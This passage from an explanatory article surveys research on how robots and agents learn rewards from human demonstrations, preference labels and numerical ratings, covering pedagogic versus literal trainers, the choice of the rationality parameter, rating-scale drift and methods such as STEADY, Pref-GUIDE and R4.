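The argument is theoretical, with no human participants, and depends on people using the signal. A novice who wants shape B and doesn't know about the signal will start at the side half the time, and the pedagogic robot will then build the wrong shape. If 20% of people want shape A, the literal robot builds the right shape 80% of the time, whoever is using it. The pedagogic robot builds the right shape every time for people who use the signal, but only 60% of the time for people who don't. It is the better choice if more than half of its users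 know the signal.

### Teaching people what the method expects

Developers could also train people to behave as the software assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with preference labels for a simple driving game. The car loses a point for each move, and gains a point for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

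Suppose one clip shows the car collecting a coin as it drives away from the destination, and another shows it heading straight there without a coin. Most methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, which is the one with the coin. Other methods assume that people judge by regret, or how far the car's decisions fall short of the best possible ones, which favours the direct route. Judging by regret is harder, because the trainer has to know what the best decisions would have been.

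The researchers taught ten people to judge by total reward, taught ten to judge by regret, and gave another ten no such training. Both kinds of training made people's labels fit the intended assumption better (p < 0.01), but a better fit did not always produce a better reward model. Training in regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often, but training in total reward gave comparatively poor results.

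When people learned the rule in one game and then labelled clips from another, training in total reward still had an effect, but training in regret, which required more skill, did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning both regret and a new game tired people out.

### Does the same apply to experts and novices?

Milli and Dragan's theorem concerns teaching, not skill at the task. Their literal and pedagogic humans both know the goal, but only the pedagogic human acts to teach it, and someone who excels at the task can still be literal. A gardener with 30 years' experience who takes the pavement out of habit will mislead a robot that assumes the gardener is teaching, just as a beginner would.

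The proof would also cover task skill, but only if a system designed for novices learns at least as well from an expert as from a novice. That condition is plausible but not guaranteed, since the habits of experienced dog trainers seem to have slowed one of Loftin and colleagues' algorithms.

Ghosal and colleagues also recommend that developers who cannot estimate the rationality parameter β accurately guess too low rather than too high. Suppose one of two folds is better by one unit, and a robot has only a trainer's choice to infer which. If a novice with β = 0.5 picks the left fold, the robot should assign a 62% probability to that fold being better. If it assumes β = 3, it will assign 95%. If it instead assumes β = 0.5 for an expert whose β is 3, it will assign only 62% when it should assign 95%, but a few more labels could make up for that.

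Ghosal and colleagues also prove that an overestimate makes a trainer's mistakes more damaging. If someone chooses an option that is worse than the best one by some loss, then under the true reward

P(this choice) ≤ exp(−β · loss)

If a mistake has a loss of 1, the limit on its probability is 61% at β = 0.5 and 5% at β = 3. A robot that assumes a high β therefore tends to reject the true reward in favour of one under which the mistake looks sensible. If the trainer never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations whatever β the robot assumes. Overestimating β also did more harm than underestimating it in their simulations.

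Both cautious approaches learn less than they could from a skilled trainer. A literal robot misses information that the trainer deliberately put into a demonstration, and a low β gives the trainer's labels too little weight.

### When seven out of ten means "bad"

Software that learns from numerical ratings relies on trainers to use the scale consistently. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) tested this in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*. Ninety crowdworkers watched 200 short clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half rated each clip with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The last 100 clips repeated the first 100, but the researchers did not tell the participants.

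The table shows how often people gave the same clip the same rating twice, and how often this would happen if they chose every rating at random with equal probability:

| Ratings that count as the same | People | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same thumb | 76.3% | 50% |
| Same score | 25.2% | 9% |
| Scores within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| Scores within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

Ignoring small differences, scores were about as repeatable as thumbs. But some changes were shifts in people's standards rather than noise. Ratings differed significantly between the first and second halves for 27 of the 45 people who gave scores and 15 of the 45 who gave thumbs. Among those whose average score shifted noticeably, 25 became more generous and 16 became stricter.

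People also used different parts of the scale. If someone gives mostly scores from 6 to 10, a 7 is probably criticism. Software that subtracts the midpoint of 5 will turn that 7 into a reward of +2.

Yu and colleagues' solution, STEADY (Stabilizing Teacher Assessment Dynamics), sorts each person's scores into a positive and a negative group. It first splits the first 20 scores at their average. It then tries each new score in both groups and keeps the placement that leaves the groups further apart. Suppose the positive group contains 9 and 10 and the negative group contains 6 and 7. Adding a new 7 to the positive group would leave the averages 2.2 points apart, and adding it to the negative group would leave them 2.8 apart, so the 7 goes in the negative group. If a score could plausibly belong to either group, STEADY also swaps outliers between the groups to reduce their overlap.

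Finally, STEADY gives more weight to scores that are extreme for their group and less to scores that lean towards the other group. The learning algorithm therefore receives a "good" or "bad" label and an indication of how strongly the person meant it.

Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's feedback and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. Total reward could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on scores rescaled with STEADY averaged 4.22 points more than those trained on thumbs and 5.12 more than those trained on raw scores minus 5. Scores therefore did better than thumbs only after rescaling. However, Yu and colleagues developed and tested STEADY on the same data from one simple task. They also had no expert group, so the study doesn't show whether experts use the scale more steadily.

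### Newer ways to read a rating

STEADY adjusts to how each person uses the scale, but it keeps old scores in its groups even if that person's standards change. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) address such changes by comparing only ratings given close together. They reanalysed the feedback of the 50 people who had trained agents with GUIDE. Their software turns ten consecutive ratings, covering about five seconds, into 45 preference labels and treats small differences as ties. A trainer who praises exploration at first and criticises it ten minutes later no longer gives contradictory data.

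With feedback from the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, this method worked better than GUIDE's original reward model in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than the original in the treasure hunt. The conversion removes the effect of slow changes in a trainer's standards, but it doesn't correct poor judgment.

Ji and Chen then had the reward models of all 50 people vote on each comparison and trained every agent on the outcome. This gave the best results in both groups and nearly eliminated the advantage of the top 15. But it requires feedback from many people, which someone training a robot at home doesn't have.

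R4, the method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), doesn't assume that the steps on a rating scale are equal. It takes one clip from each rating category and trains the reward model to put the clips in the right order, so it doesn't matter how much better "good" is than "neutral". An earlier method divided the range of possible rewards into fixed bands, one for each category, and pushed every clip towards the middle of its band.

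Kharyal and colleagues let eight people choose how many rating categories to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. R4's agents learned faster and earned more reward than the earlier method's on both tasks (p < 0.006). The study did not compare experts with novices. R4 compares ratings given at different times, so a trainer whose standards change during a session could still mislead the agent.
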